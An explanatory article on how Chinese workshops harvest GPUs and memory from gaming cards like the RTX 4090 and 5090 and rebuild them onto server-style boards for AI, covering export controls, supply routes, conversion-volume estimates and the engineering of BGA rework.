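# Harvesting and reworking AI chips from gaming cards and retired servers

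## What a graphics card is made of and why its chip is worth moving

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a computer and carries a graphics processing unit (GPU), along with the memory, power supply and cooling that the GPU needs. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once. Games use this to draw images, and AI programs use it to multiply the large tables of numbers that make up a neural network, so the same chip can suit a gamer or an AI company. Since 2023 at the latest, workshops have made a business of taking GPUs and memory chips off gaming cards, or off dead and retired boards, and soldering them onto new boards that fit AI servers. Nearly all the reported workshops are in China.

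Removing working chips in this way is usually called harvesting, and the card they come from is the donor card. Rework is a broader term for any removal and resoldering of parts, whether on the same board or another. A converted card is one that a workshop builds on a new board from harvested parts. Much of the published detail concerns one donor, the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that the American chip designer Nvidia released in October 2022 at $1,599.

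### The parts of an RTX 4090

The die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, is at the centre of the card. Nvidia calls this one AD102. It measures 608.5 square millimetres and holds 76.3 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's white paper on the chip family. The full design has 144 processing blocks, and the RTX 4090 uses 128 of them. Nvidia disables the rest, and moving the chip to a new board does not re-enable them.

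The die's contacts are too small and too close together to join a circuit board directly, so the die sits on a package, a small carrier whose wiring connects the contacts to a more widely spaced grid of solder balls on its underside. Those balls hold the package to the board and carry all power and signals between the two. Workshops move the whole package, with the die still on it. Removal ruins the solder balls, so technicians must replace them before the package can go onto another board, a step called reballing.

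Twelve GDDR6X memory chips of 2 GB each sit around the package, giving the card 24 GB in total. Each chip connects to the GPU over 32 data lines, so the twelve together form a 384-bit memory bus. At 21 gigabits per second on each line, the card can move 384 × 21 ÷ 8 = 1,008 gigabytes per second. Capacity matters as much as speed for AI work, since a model runs fastest when all its weights (the numbers it learned in training) fit in this memory. At two bytes per weight, 24 GB holds at most 12 billion weights, with no space left for working data.

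The power circuits step the computer's 12-volt supply down to the roughly one volt that the GPU runs on, at currents of hundreds of amperes. Igor's Lab's *Teardown* of Nvidia's own version of the card found twenty power stages for the GPU, each able to carry up to 70 amperes, and three more power phases for the memory. One controller chip runs them all. A small chip nearby stores the VBIOS, the card's firmware, with the settings that describe the board and its memory. According to the hardware news site Tom's Hardware, the firmware also checks at start-up that the GPU's device ID, a code embedded in the chip, matches the one on record. A GPU moved to a different board therefore needs firmware that matches both.

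The board is harder to design than it looks. For the RTX 4090, Nvidia added two layers to the board of its predecessor, the RTX 3090, and changed the insulating material, partly to keep the memory signals clean. Anyone designing a replacement board has to handle the same signals and currents.

Most of what a buyer sees is the cooler. The card draws up to 450 watts, and almost all of that turns into heat. Nvidia's design removes this heat with a vapor chamber (a flat, sealed metal box in which water evaporates above the GPU and condenses elsewhere), six heat pipes, a large stack of aluminium fins and two 116 mm fans. The review site TechPowerUp measured the whole card at 31 by 14 centimetres and 2,181 grams, and Igor's Lab found that the cooler accounts for most of that weight.

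### Which parts hold the value

The parts that workshops discard are a good guide to what they want. In November 2023, when the first workshops were stripping $1,599 RTX 4090s in bulk, the bare boards and coolers turned up on Chinese second-hand markets, sometimes for less than $50, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*.

Prices for new parts also suggest that the GPU is the card's most valuable component. Tom's Hardware later reported on a kit, sold in China for about $142, that contains a cooler and a new board without its GPU or memory. A single GDDR6X chip cost $24, so the twelve on an RTX 4090 come to $288. The board, cooler and memory therefore total about $430, which leaves nearly $1,200 of the list price for the GPU. This estimate is rough because the prices come from different years and the kit is not Nvidia's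 own board. But the GPU's share is so large that better figures would be unlikely to change that ranking.

Fraudsters have also concluded that the chip is worth removing from the card. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes a card whose GPU was a piece of plastic marked with production dates in 2030, and whose memory did not work. The buyer paid $222 for roughly the same parts that a harvesting workshop discards.

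### Gaming, workstation and data-center cards

Nvidia sells the same AD102 die on gaming cards, on workstation cards for professional desktop machines used in design or film work, and on data-center cards for servers. Nvidia states that the workstation version runs at 300 watts, compared with 450 for the gaming card. The L40, a data-center card, offers the clearest comparison, and the figures below come from Nvidia's white paper.

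| | GeForce RTX 4090 (gaming) | L40 (data center) |
|---|---|---|
| Die | AD102 | AD102 |
| Processing blocks in use | 128 of 144 | 142 of 144 |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 48 GB GDDR6 with error correction |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 864 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 300 W |
| Width | 3 slots | 2 slots |
| Cooling | Its own fans | Passive; the server's fans supply the air |

Error correction lets the memory detect and repair a flipped bit, which is useful when a job runs for weeks. The L40 also has somewhat more of the die enabled. The other differences between the two products are mostly outside the chip, in the amount of memory on the board, the power it delivers and the shape of the cooler. A workshop with a suitable board can change all of those.

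Nvidia's bigger data-center GPUs, such as the A100 and H100, instead use HBM, memory stacked in layers inside the GPU's own package. The memory therefore moves with the package, and soldering more chips to the board can't add capacity.

### Why a gaming card fits badly in a server

Computer makers measure the width of a card in slots, each about two centimetres wide. An RTX 4090 takes up three or four slots, so a chassis eight slots wide can hold only two of them, compared with four two-slot cards. In *Chinese Factories Dismantling Thousands of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 “Gaming” GPUs*, Mujtaba gives this bulk as the reason for the conversions. He also notes that the software needs little or no change, because AI programs already run on the RTX 4090 as sold.

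Airflow is a problem as well as width. The fans on Nvidia's card draw air in from below, push it through the fins and release it at the top, into the computer's case. This works well when the card has space around it, but in a row of cards packed side by side, each one blocks its neighbour's intake and draws in its neighbour's hot air. Slimming the card is not enough to solve this, because Nvidia's own version of the newer RTX 5090 is just two slots wide and still relies on air passing through the card. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5090 With An Old School Blower-Style Cooler Breaks Cover* presents that design as quite different from the ones that workshops build for tight spaces.

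Those use a blower, a single fan inside a closed shroud that drives air along the card and out through the metal bracket at the back of the machine, so heat does not collect between the cards. Builders usually move the power plug as well. On a converted RTX 5090D, a variant for the Chinese market, TechPowerUp found the plug at the rear of the card, where the cables do not get in the way of stacking.

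Blowers are loud, and makers normally keep them for workstation cards that run at lower power, as TechPowerUp pointed out in June 2025. Nvidia dropped them from its own gaming cards with the generation it launched in 2018. A few companies, including Manli, MSI and AFOX, sold RTX 4090s with factory-fitted blowers, but by late 2023 these were almost impossible to find in China. Buyers will pay more for a card just because it has the blower shape. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported blower versions of several current gaming cards on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The cheapest, an RTX 5060 Ti, cost about $573, roughly $100 more than the ordinary version.

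### Four kinds of modification

News stories about "modified" cards cover at least four different jobs. The simplest is replacing the cooler. A technician unscrews the heatsink and fans and fits others. TechPowerUp estimates that someone who knows the card can take Nvidia's version apart in a few minutes. The technician doesn't melt any solder, and the GPU, memory, firmware and board all stay together.

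A repair replaces whatever has failed and returns the same card to its owner. It can involve difficult soldering, because technicians may have to remove a GPU with broken joints, give it new solder balls and put it back. In Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan, one man the reporters met thought this was no big deal. Tom's Hardware reports that technicians also learned to switch off a faulty memory channel in firmware, which led to RTX 3090s being sold with 20 GB of memory instead of 24 GB. When the board can't be repaired, the shop may salvage the GPU instead, making the broken card a donor.

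To make a converted card, a workshop permanently moves the GPU package and the memory from the donor's board to a board of another design. The memory capacity can stay the same. Workshops probably do this instead of just changing the cooler because the donor boards differ so much. Asus, one of the companies that design their own boards around Nvidia's GPU, gave its version 24 power phases for the GPU and four for the memory, according to TechPowerUp's *ASUS GeForce RTX 4090 STRIX OC Review*, and other makers laid out their boards differently. With one standard board, a workshop can take in cards from any maker and make a single product that fits a single cooler.

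Making an "RTX 4090 48 GB" means moving the GPU from an RTX 4090 to a new board, because the original has only twelve places for memory chips, all on one side and all full. The new board has places on both sides, a layout known as clamshell, in which two chips share each 32-bit connection. Twenty-four 2 GB chips then give 48 GB, twice the original capacity, while the bus stays 384 bits wide. The card also needs modified firmware.

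Reports about the same card can disagree about what work was done on it. When pictures of the RTX 5090D with a blower appeared in April 2025, HotHardware described the card as modified to work with the blower design, which could mean a change of cooler. TechPowerUp wrote that the builders had mounted the GPU on a new board. The power plug's new position supports TechPowerUp's version, because the plug is soldered to the board and moving it usually means using a new board.

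### Export limits and the first workshop reports

US export controls gave people a reason to move these chips. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 to China, including Hong Kong, according to a company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported Nvidia's warning that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. The RTX 4090 came out weeks later and stayed outside the limits for a year. On 17 October 2023 the government announced a wider rule based on performance thresholds, and Nvidia (2023) told investors that it covered the RTX 4090 by name, in the same list as the L40 and the H100. Cards already in China became scarce, and Tom's Hardware put the price there at over $2,700 by late November.

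That same month, a user of Tieba, a forum run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, described visiting a workshop that was taking RTX 4090s apart. The user's photographs showed pallets of boxed cards from Palit and Gainward, and others from Asus, Gigabyte, Colorful and Zotac. Workers removed the coolers, took the GPU and GDDR6X chips off each board, and put them on what the post called a "special reference" board with a two-slot blower. They then tested the finished cards with graphics stress tests and AI programs before sending them to Chinese AI companies. Wccftech's *Repurposed NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 AI GPUs For Chinese Market Pictured* shows one such card, which still has four monitor sockets that a server doesn't need.

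Nearly all the early coverage in English came from the post. Mujtaba's article relayed it, and TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023) and Custom PC's *Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs being transformed into AI cards in China* both drew on his version, so the number of articles adds little evidence. TechPowerUp noted that nobody outside the workshops knew how many GPUs the process destroyed. The account also doesn't show anyone breaking the new rule, despite headlines about sidestepping a ban, because the cards had reportedly reached China before the rule took effect.

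Better evidence came later, when a factory manager described the same work to the Financial Times, in a report summarised by Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, and Gamers Nexus spoke to repair shops in person in 2025. The trade has since moved to newer donor cards. *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka*, published by the Polish technology site Spider's Web in October 2026, reported on a secretly filmed video of Chinese factories converting the RTX 5090 for AI servers.

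## Where the chips come from and how many cards are converted

The US rule of October 2023 stopped workshops from buying RTX 4090s from ordinary Chinese distributors, which had been the easiest way to get donor cards. Workshops have since turned to models that Nvidia made for China, cards that traders bring in from other countries, and used cards. Estimates of how many cards they convert range from about a thousand a month at one factory in 2023 to thousands a day in 2026, but the evidence for the higher figures is much weaker.

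### Old stock and China-only models

The first chips came from new cards that had reached China before the rule. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia had moved a large inventory there in anticipation. That stock was limited, and by January 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Financial Times report, Chinese factories were buying batches of the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower card that Nvidia had just released for the Chinese market, to see whether its parts were worth harvesting.

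One factory manager saw a "significant" gap in performance between the two cards, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024), which suggested that the slower RTX 4090D might not suit the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Still, by 2025 RTX 4090Ds converted to 48 GB of memory were on sale in China.

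Specialists rebuilt cards from the next generation too. AleksandarK, in *Chinese Firms Equip GeForce RTX 5090D with Blower-Type Coolers for AI Workstations*, called the rebuilt version of the China-only RTX 5090D an excellent choice for smaller AI labs. In August 2025 Nvidia added a weaker version, the RTX 5090D V2, with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB, according to 권 of ZDNet Korea (2026), in *게임용 지포스 RTX 5090, 중국서 AI 가속기로 둔갑*. Shortly before its release, Khan, in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI*, expected the V2 to end up in gamers' machines because it would have less to offer AI companies.

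Even the V2 may not have stayed on the market without interruption. Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* reported that the Chinese authorities had banned the card, although Nvidia had designed it for China. Colorful, a Chinese card maker, denied this at the Computex trade show and said it was still making and selling the V2, according to Digital Citizen's *Colorful says RTX 5090 D v2 is not banned in China*. Colorful should know, since it sells the card, but it also has a commercial reason to reassure its customers.

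Nvidia sold the RTX 4090D and 5090D openly in China, so a converted card of either model may have been traded legally until it reached the workshop. Any count of conversions may therefore include cards that were never smuggled. Similarly, pictures of a Chinese factory stripping gaming cards don't prove smuggling unless the viewer can tell which model is being stripped.

### RTX 5090s from outside China

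Nvidia does not officially sell the ordinary RTX 5090 in China, but traders there seem to get plenty of them. In October 2025 a Reddit user posted a photograph of unattended pallets on a Chinese street. The pallets held hundreds of RTX 5090s from the card maker MSI, according to Tom's Hardware's *MSI fervently denies RTX 5090 sales in China*. Grey-market imports are common, according to heise online's *MSI*, but the number of new cards in what looked like a single delivery was surprising.

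MSI (2025) answered within days that it had never sold the RTX 5090 in China and offered only the two D models there. It said its serial-number records traced the cards mainly to retail markets in other countries, from which unauthorised distributors and resellers had imported them. MSI is well placed to know this, since a maker can match a serial number to the first sale. But its statement contains no numbers, and the company has an obvious interest in saying that the leak occurred outside its own supply chain. Hundreds of cards on pallets look more like a wholesale order than shop purchases, although a reseller could have pooled many small lots. No one has shown that these particular cards went to a workshop.

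Cards that look like finished conversions have also turned up for sale. TechPowerUp published photographs of stacks of unbranded "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo" cards from Goofish, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Boxes in the background were labelled as blower versions of the RTX 4090 and RTX 4070, which TechPowerUp thought might be a disguise. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* reported that a third-party shop on JD, a big Chinese retail site, had briefly listed a 32 GB RTX 5090 with a blower. These listings show that sellers have stock and that some feel little need to hide it, but they don't show how many cards there are.

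Some of the stripping happens before the chips reach China. For an investigation first released as a video in August 2025, Gamers Nexus spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who buys graphics cards, strips them and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies, which the outlet describes as a violation of US export law. Sending only the GPU saves the exporter the cost of shipping a heavy cooler that the workshop would discard.

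A Gamers Nexus viewer also met a smuggler the outlet calls "The Plug", who drove around several western US states in a Prius fitted with a rig for testing GPUs. He was probably buying from people whose cards might not work, since boxed cards from a distributor would hardly need testing in a car. In Hong Kong and mainland China, the reporters found middlemen who match suppliers with buyers. Several people answered the same question with the same Chinese idiom, which means turning a blind eye.

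These first-hand interviews are stronger evidence than most of what exists on supply. They establish that the route from American sellers to Chinese buyers is real, but a handful of interviews can't establish how many GPUs travel along it. Gamers Nexus values the whole black market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure is for high-end AI GPUs in general. There is also some official evidence of diversion. In the week the video was released, the US Department of Justice had two Chinese nationals arrested in California over the alleged smuggling of GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars. Even if prosecutors prove that case, that would still not show that anyone put the GPUs on new boards.

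### Used cards and resale by data centers

Some of the cards used for conversions must be second-hand, although news reports concentrate on new, boxed ones. AleksandarK traces the RTX 5090D conversions to specialist firms that had earlier modified RTX 3090s and 4090s. The RTX 3090 dates from 2020, so anyone converting one today is almost certainly starting with a used card. Repair shops also supply a smaller number of salvaged GPUs. The split between new and used donor cards is unknown.

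In 2025, cards also began moving out of data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reported that operators were refurbishing 48 GB cards and selling them for up to about $5,500 each. It attributed the sales to overcapacity, because an AI data center has to use more than 70 to 75 percent of its capacity to make a profit and actual rates were below 20 percent. Some operators had bought their hardware with bank loans and were selling idle GPUs to repay the loans.

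The story comes from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, and other accounts of it are less definite about the motive. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* mentions overcapacity but also the possibility that operators were making way for newer technology. It adds that selling an idle GPU brings in money sooner than waiting to rent it out. These explanations could all be true, since an operator who had debts and wanted newer hardware would have reason to sell.

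Tom's Hardware was unsure whether the data centers had ever used the cards. If they hadn't, the operators were in effect dealers clearing surplus stock. Either way, data centers usually run blower cards, which the sellers would have to modify again for ordinary consumers. A tally of conversion jobs can therefore count the same GPU twice, once when it is modified for a data center and again when it is modified for resale.

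The resales also suggest that China was short of particular chips, or that the buyers who needed chips didn't have them, more than that it was short of GPUs in general. In the same year that some operators sold RTX 4090Ds they didn't have enough work for, other buyers paid for converted RTX 5090s. No published figure shows how many cards the data centers sold.

### One factory's count

The most specific figure for conversions comes from a factory manager quoted in a Financial Times report of 10 January 2024. He said his workers had taken apart more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023, over four times as many as in November. Tom's Hardware puts the November total at around 1,000. Taking apart 4,000 cards in December works out to about 130 a day.

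The manager was describing a recent month at his own factory, so he was in a position to know the number. But the newspaper did not name him, and he might have rounded up to attract customers. His figure also counts cards taken apart, not working converted cards. Some GPUs and memory chips presumably fail during conversion, and he gave no failure rate.

December 2023 was also an unusual month. The new rule was only weeks old, and the factory's customers were those who hadn't stocked up on AI chips before it. TrendForce lists publicly traded companies and small AI labs, while Tom's Hardware writes of "public enterprises", which could also mean state-owned firms. A rush of late buyers could push output well above normal, so multiplying the December figure by twelve gives a rough idea of what one factory could do in a year, but may overstate what it actually did.

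The Financial Times put the whole trade at thousands of cards a month, based on two factory managers and two chip buyers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. If one factory handled 4,000 cards in December, then either it did much of the country's work or the national total was well above a few thousand. The four sources could not have seen every workshop in China, so the total may well have been higher than they knew.

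In the reply that AI Business quotes, Nvidia said that taking gaming cards apart "is not a viable way to create data center compute clusters for AI", but it did not dispute the count. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, called the practice desperate and compared it to making art with a kitchen knife. Both comments are about how useful the cards are, and neither is a reason to doubt that the factories were busy.

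### Two videos of RTX 5090 lines

In 2025 a creator called Ajian Talk posted a video on the Chinese video site Bilibili, filmed inside a production line for converted RTX 5090s. 3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI focused makeovers in China* identifies the operator as a Shenzhen company known as "CT". The footage shows stacks of retail boxes with their packaging and protective films, which suggests the cards are new, not used. Workers test each card before they take it apart, and machines do most of the removal and soldering. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes this as far beyond what one would expect of a small workshop.

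This is good evidence that at least one company had equipped itself for volume work, since automated soldering equipment would make little sense for a few dozen cards, but it is poor evidence of how many cards the company converted. Khan wrote that the company had "probably" converted thousands of RTX 5090s in all, which is a guess based on how the factory looked. TechRadar put "thousands" in its headline but gave no count in the article. According to Wccftech's *Chinese labs create custom RTX 5090 with higher VRAM*, the channel later wrote in the comments that the supply of RTX 5090s in China was stable. If so, the factory wasn't short of donor cards, but the channel is not a neutral source because it had access to the factory.

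On 23 October 2026, the Hong Kong technology outlet HKEPC published the second video, which shows a large workshop. A month earlier, it had reported that Chinese firms were buying high-end cards in bulk to convert them for AI workstations. 권 describes the workshop as closer to a small manufacturer than to a repair shop, with some workers taking cards apart along a production line and others inspecting the results. The donor cards came from Asus, Gigabyte, PNY and Nvidia. This mix suggests that the operator bought cards wherever it could, since a diverted shipment from one maker would be more uniform.

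Reports differ on how many cards the footage shows. Spider's Web counted dozens on the benches, including some of Asus's expensive ROG Astral models, and 권 reported hundreds in all. *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (Fox and Lion, 2026), a short summary, reports that Tom's Hardware estimated workshops were converting thousands of cards a day, but notes that the estimate relies on leaked footage.

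A video can show how many cards are in a room, but output depends on how fast they pass through it. A few hundred cards could be one day's work or a month's, and only a delivery record or a long recording would show which. Even at the better-documented factory of 2023, hundreds of cards in view would have been several days' supply. Converting thousands a day would take many workshops of this size or a few much larger ones, and the footage shows only one. Schräer (2026), in *China*, seems right to say that nobody can tell from the video how many RTX 5090s workshops convert, who gets the finished cards, or how much the conversions contribute to the shortage of RTX 5090s in shops.

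That shortage has other possible causes. Jeff Fisher, who runs Nvidia's consumer business, said on 16 October 2026 that there were some constraints on the RTX 5090's supply chain and production capacity, and that the company was doing its best to supply the card. Fox and Lion relays a report that Nvidia had stopped making it altogether. Either account could explain the shortage without conversions, so the shortage is weak evidence for a high conversion rate.

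### How large the trade could be

None of the published figures for conversions comes from Nvidia or a government. The table sorts them by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Figure | Period | Origin | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 4,000 cards in a month at one factory | December 2023 | A factory manager, in TrendForce's summary of the Financial Times | Unnamed witness with direct knowledge |
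| Thousands of cards a month across the trade | Around the end of 2023 | Two managers and two chip buyers, in China Economic Review's summary | Unnamed witnesses, each with a partial view |
| "Probably" thousands in total at one company | Up to mid-2025 | Khan | Press estimate from a video |
| Hundreds of cards at one workshop | October 2026 | HKEPC, as reported by 권 | Video |
| Thousands of cards a day | October 2026 | Tom's Hardware, as summarised by Fox and Lion | Press estimate from a video |

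Worldwide sales offer a rough check on the last of these. Jon Peddie Research estimated that makers shipped about 12.5 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026, as 권 reports. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 a day, workshops would process about 180,000 cards a quarter, or 1.5 percent of that total. Their share of RTX 5090s would have to be many times greater, because the total includes cheap cards and the RTX 5090 is the most expensive gaming card Nvidia makes. The estimate isn't impossible, but it implies that workshops in China were taking a large part of the RTX 5090 supply.

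In the same shipment data, desktop card shipments rose 5.9 percent on the previous quarter, or roughly 700,000 cards, at a time of year when GPU shipments normally fall. Desktop processor shipments fell over the same period, so people were not simply building more gaming PCs. Some observers suspected that large buyers wanted the cards for other uses. Those buyers could include workshops, but also companies that use unmodified gaming cards for AI, and the figures cover every model from every maker.

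Chinese AI companies reportedly bought about one million Nvidia GPUs in a year. At its December 2023 rate, the factory in the Financial Times report would have taken apart about 48,000 cards in a year, equal to about 5 percent of those purchases. At the estimated 2,000 cards a day, the trade would produce 730,000 a year, equal to nearly three quarters of what those companies reportedly bought from all sellers. A trade that size would be hard to miss, which is another reason to treat the daily estimate with caution.

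These percentages are rough. The figure of one million counts purchases without a breakdown by model and seller, so it's unclear whether it includes converted cards. It may also leave out universities and other buyers that are not AI companies. It counts a data-center GPU the same as a gaming chip that does much less work, so the workshops' share of China's computing power is probably smaller than their share of its GPUs.

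The number of smuggled donor cards is even less certain than the total number of donor cards. Old RTX 4090 stock and the D models could enter China legally. 권 suspects that ordinary RTX 5090s were smuggled or shipped through third countries, and some unauthorised step seems very likely because neither Nvidia nor MSI officially sells the card in China. But as Schräer points out, the October 2026 footage does not prove where the cards came from or that any particular person broke an export rule. A European shop may have lawfully sold a card to someone who lied about its destination. Working out the smuggled share would require knowing how many donor cards of each model the workshops use and how each batch crossed the border. So far, only card makers such as MSI are known to have even part of that information.

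## How a GPU and its memory are moved to a new board

A conversion follows much the same order as an ordinary chip replacement. The workshop tests the donor card, removes its cooler, unsolders the GPU and memory, gives them new solder balls, solders them to the new board, inspects the joints, loads firmware and runs the finished card under load. Engineers have studied most of these steps for decades because companies often want to replace one faulty chip without scrapping an expensive board.

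*Recommended Rework Procedure for PBGA Packages*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, covers plastic packages that connect to the board through a grid of solder balls, known as a ball grid array (BGA). GPUs and their memory chips connect in the same way, although a GPU package is larger and leaves the die exposed. The guide is for people who want to keep the board and replace a bad chip, and it advises against reusing any part that has been removed.

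Harvesting reverses those priorities. The workshop throws the old board away, so it only has to protect the parts it will reuse, above all the GPU, which can account for most of the donor card's value. A chip maker can't vouch for heating it didn't control and has no reason to encourage second-hand parts, so its advice against reuse doesn't prove that reused chips fail. Still, every converted card contains parts that this manufacturer would advise against reusing.

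### Taking the donor card apart

On the automated RTX 5090 line filmed in 2025, workers tested every card before dismantling it. If a card passes this test but the finished card fails, the workshop probably caused the fault rather than bought a bad GPU. A short test can miss an intermittent fault, and it can also reject a card whose GPU is good.

One MSI RTX 4090 bent until its board cracked, probably because nothing supported its weight, and the crack destroyed the copper traces to some of the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Modders use jumper wires and a custom BIOS to save a damaged RTX 4090* describes how two Brazilian repairers, Paulo Gomes and Jefferson Silva, bypassed the broken power lines with wires and used firmware to switch off the memory they couldn't reconnect. The card then ran with 20 GB. Its GPU and at least ten of its twelve memory chips had survived, so a workshop could have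 harvested nearly all the parts it wanted even though the card didn't start before the repair.

Removing the cooler is the easiest step, but it exposes the bare die, and a heatsink that comes away at an angle can chip the silicon. Plastic packages and circuit boards also slowly absorb moisture from the air. Soldering heat turns this moisture to steam, which can split a package open from the inside, a failure engineers call popcorn cracking. Analog Devices strongly recommends drying the whole board in an oven before any rework. Drying takes hours, so a workshop with thousands of cards has a motive to skip it, and the published accounts of Chinese workshops don't mention it.

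The technician then heats the package until all the solder under it has melted, and lifts it off with a suction tool. Lifting it while some solder balls are still solid can tear copper pads loose. Too much heat, or heat for too long, can separate the layers inside the package. This damage may not be visible from outside; Analog Devices shows an example in an acoustic microscope image. Rework machines also warm the board from below, because heating only the top makes that side expand more and bends the board.

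Some manufacturers strengthen the solder joints with underfill, a resin between the package and the board. SMT007 Magazine, a trade publication for electronics assembly, describes using softening agents and carefully controlled heating to remove such parts. When a part can't be saved, technicians can mill it away in thin layers to save the board, but this is no use for harvesting because it destroys the chip.

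### New solder balls for old chips

A package comes off the board with uneven lumps of solder on its underside. The technician must remove them, clean the pads and attach a new solder ball to each pad. SMT007 Magazine reports that removing the old solder by hand with copper braid is cheap but can damage the pads, and that robots that dip the package in molten solder give more consistent results.

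The new balls must be the same size and line up with the pads, or some won't reach the board and others may merge with their neighbours. I-Connect007, another trade outlet, warns about leftover flux, the chemical that cleans metal surfaces so solder sticks. Residue between two contacts can let metal slowly migrate from one to the other until they short-circuit. A card with this fault could pass every test at the workshop and fail months later.

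Reballing a GPU may be "no big deal", as one man in the Gamers Nexus investigation called it, for an experienced technician working on one chip, but a production line has to get far more joints right. According to Micron's *GDDR7 product brief*, a chip of GDDR7, the memory on the RTX 5090, has 266 balls. Sixteen such chips have 4,256, not counting those under the GPU. If each joint had a one in 100,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, about 4 percent of cards would have at least one bad memory joint.

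New memory chips come with solder balls already attached, so a workshop that doubles a card's memory by adding new chips has to reball only the reused half.

### Onto the new board

Placing the package is difficult mainly because the operator can't see the solder balls once it is over the board. Placement machines therefore overlay a camera image of the balls on an image of the pads. When the solder melts, its surface tension pulls a slightly misaligned package into line, but a large error joins neighbouring contacts and causes a short circuit.

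Heating the parts a second time can also warp them. If the edge of a package curls upward while the solder is molten, a ball can lift off its pad and then settle back onto it without fusing, a defect called head-in-pillow. A simple electrical test catches complete breaks and shorts, but it may miss this defect because the two surfaces still touch. The joint may then stop conducting after the card has warmed up and cooled down. A microscope shows only the outer rows of balls, so SMT007 Magazine considers X-ray inspection critical for BGA parts, ideally from several angles.

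According to Tom's Hardware, workshops can buy the new board as a $142 kit in China with most of its small components already in place, and add only the GPU and memory. VIK-on, a Russian PC technician, demonstrated the job on video with parts from an MSI RTX 4090 Suprim. That card supplied the GPU and twelve memory chips, and he took the other twelve from defective cards, which saved him the $288 that new ones would have cost.

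The kit makes the electronics much easier, but the soldering is still as hard. Harper describes the same transplant in *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* and warns readers not to attempt it.

### What repeated heating does

Repeated soldering heat weakens both the chip's package and the adhesive that holds copper pads to the board, starting at around the third pass. The industry has no hard limit on the number of passes, according to an answer on Circuitnet, an electronics-assembly site, but most companies stop at five or six, and makers of high-reliability hardware usually stop at four. Building a two-sided board takes two passes, and replacing a chip takes two more.

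A harvested GPU has used up much of that allowance by the time it reaches a customer. The card maker heated it at least once, and the workshop heated it again to remove it, to attach new balls and to mount it on the new board. Not counting any heat used to strip the old solder, that makes four passes, which is within the ordinary rule of thumb. If the joints turn out badly and the workshop repeats the job, the total rises to seven, which exceeds it.

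It helps that the new board has been reworked less than the old one. In *Effects of BGA Rework Cycles on PCB Assembly Reliability*, Liang, Barr and other engineers at EMC and Flextronics reworked the same spots on test boards up to five times. They then pushed solder balls sideways until they broke off, and bent strips of the boards until the joints gave way. The solder was not noticeably weaker after five reworks, even though the layer where it had reacted with the copper had grown more than ten micrometres thick. The weak point was the bond between the copper pads and the board, which rework weakened, with most of the loss in the first two rounds.

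A converted card avoids much of this problem because its chips sit on fresh pads. But the pads under the GPU package are old, and the tests don't cover those. The engineers also used tin-lead solder, which melts at a lower temperature than the lead-free solder now common in consumer electronics.

Results for lead-free solder are less encouraging. *Effects of multiple rework on the reliability of lead-free Ball Grid Array assemblies* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2011) reports tests in which engineers at the network-equipment maker Cisco repeatedly heated and cooled reworked boards. Multiple reworks cut the joints' characteristic life, a standard measure of how many such cycles they survive, by up to 50 percent. Some boards failed early because the copper lining of their through-holes, which connect the board's layers, had cracked. The board material expands more than copper when it gets hot, so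 every heating stretches the lining. The cracks are invisible from outside and very hard to repair.

Ma and colleagues also found severe long-term degradation where packages sat back to back on opposite sides of the board. The memory on a 48 GB card is arranged the same way, so resoldering a chip on one side also heats the joints of the chip behind it. But a figure of 50 percent would be too pessimistic for most converted cards, because the engineers reworked some boards up to five times, while a workshop solders each position on its new board once if all goes well. A card running day and night in a server also heats up and cools down less often than one in a gaming PC.

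### Fitting twice the memory

The simplest way to give a card more memory is to replace each memory chip with a higher-capacity one. VIK-on did this on an older card, the RTX 3070, replacing its 1 GB chips with 2 GB chips on the original board. The RTX 4090 already has 2 GB chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads* points out that 4 GB versions of its memory type don't exist. Doubling the RTX 4090's memory therefore requires twice as many chips.

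The GPU has no spare connections for another twelve memory chips, so the new chips have to share lines with the old ones. Micron's *GDDR6 SGRAM* datasheet describes chips that can use either 32 data lines or, at half width, 16. The setting takes effect when the chip resets. At half width, two chips can share the lines of one full-width chip, and Micron's *GDDR6 Design Guide* presents this as the way to reach higher capacities. In this arrangement, called a clamshell layout, the two chips usually sit opposite each other on the two sides of the board, which keeps the wiring short.

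The arithmetic for the RTX 4090 is as follows:

- On one side, 12 chips × 2 GB = 24 GB, and 12 × 32 lines = 384 lines.
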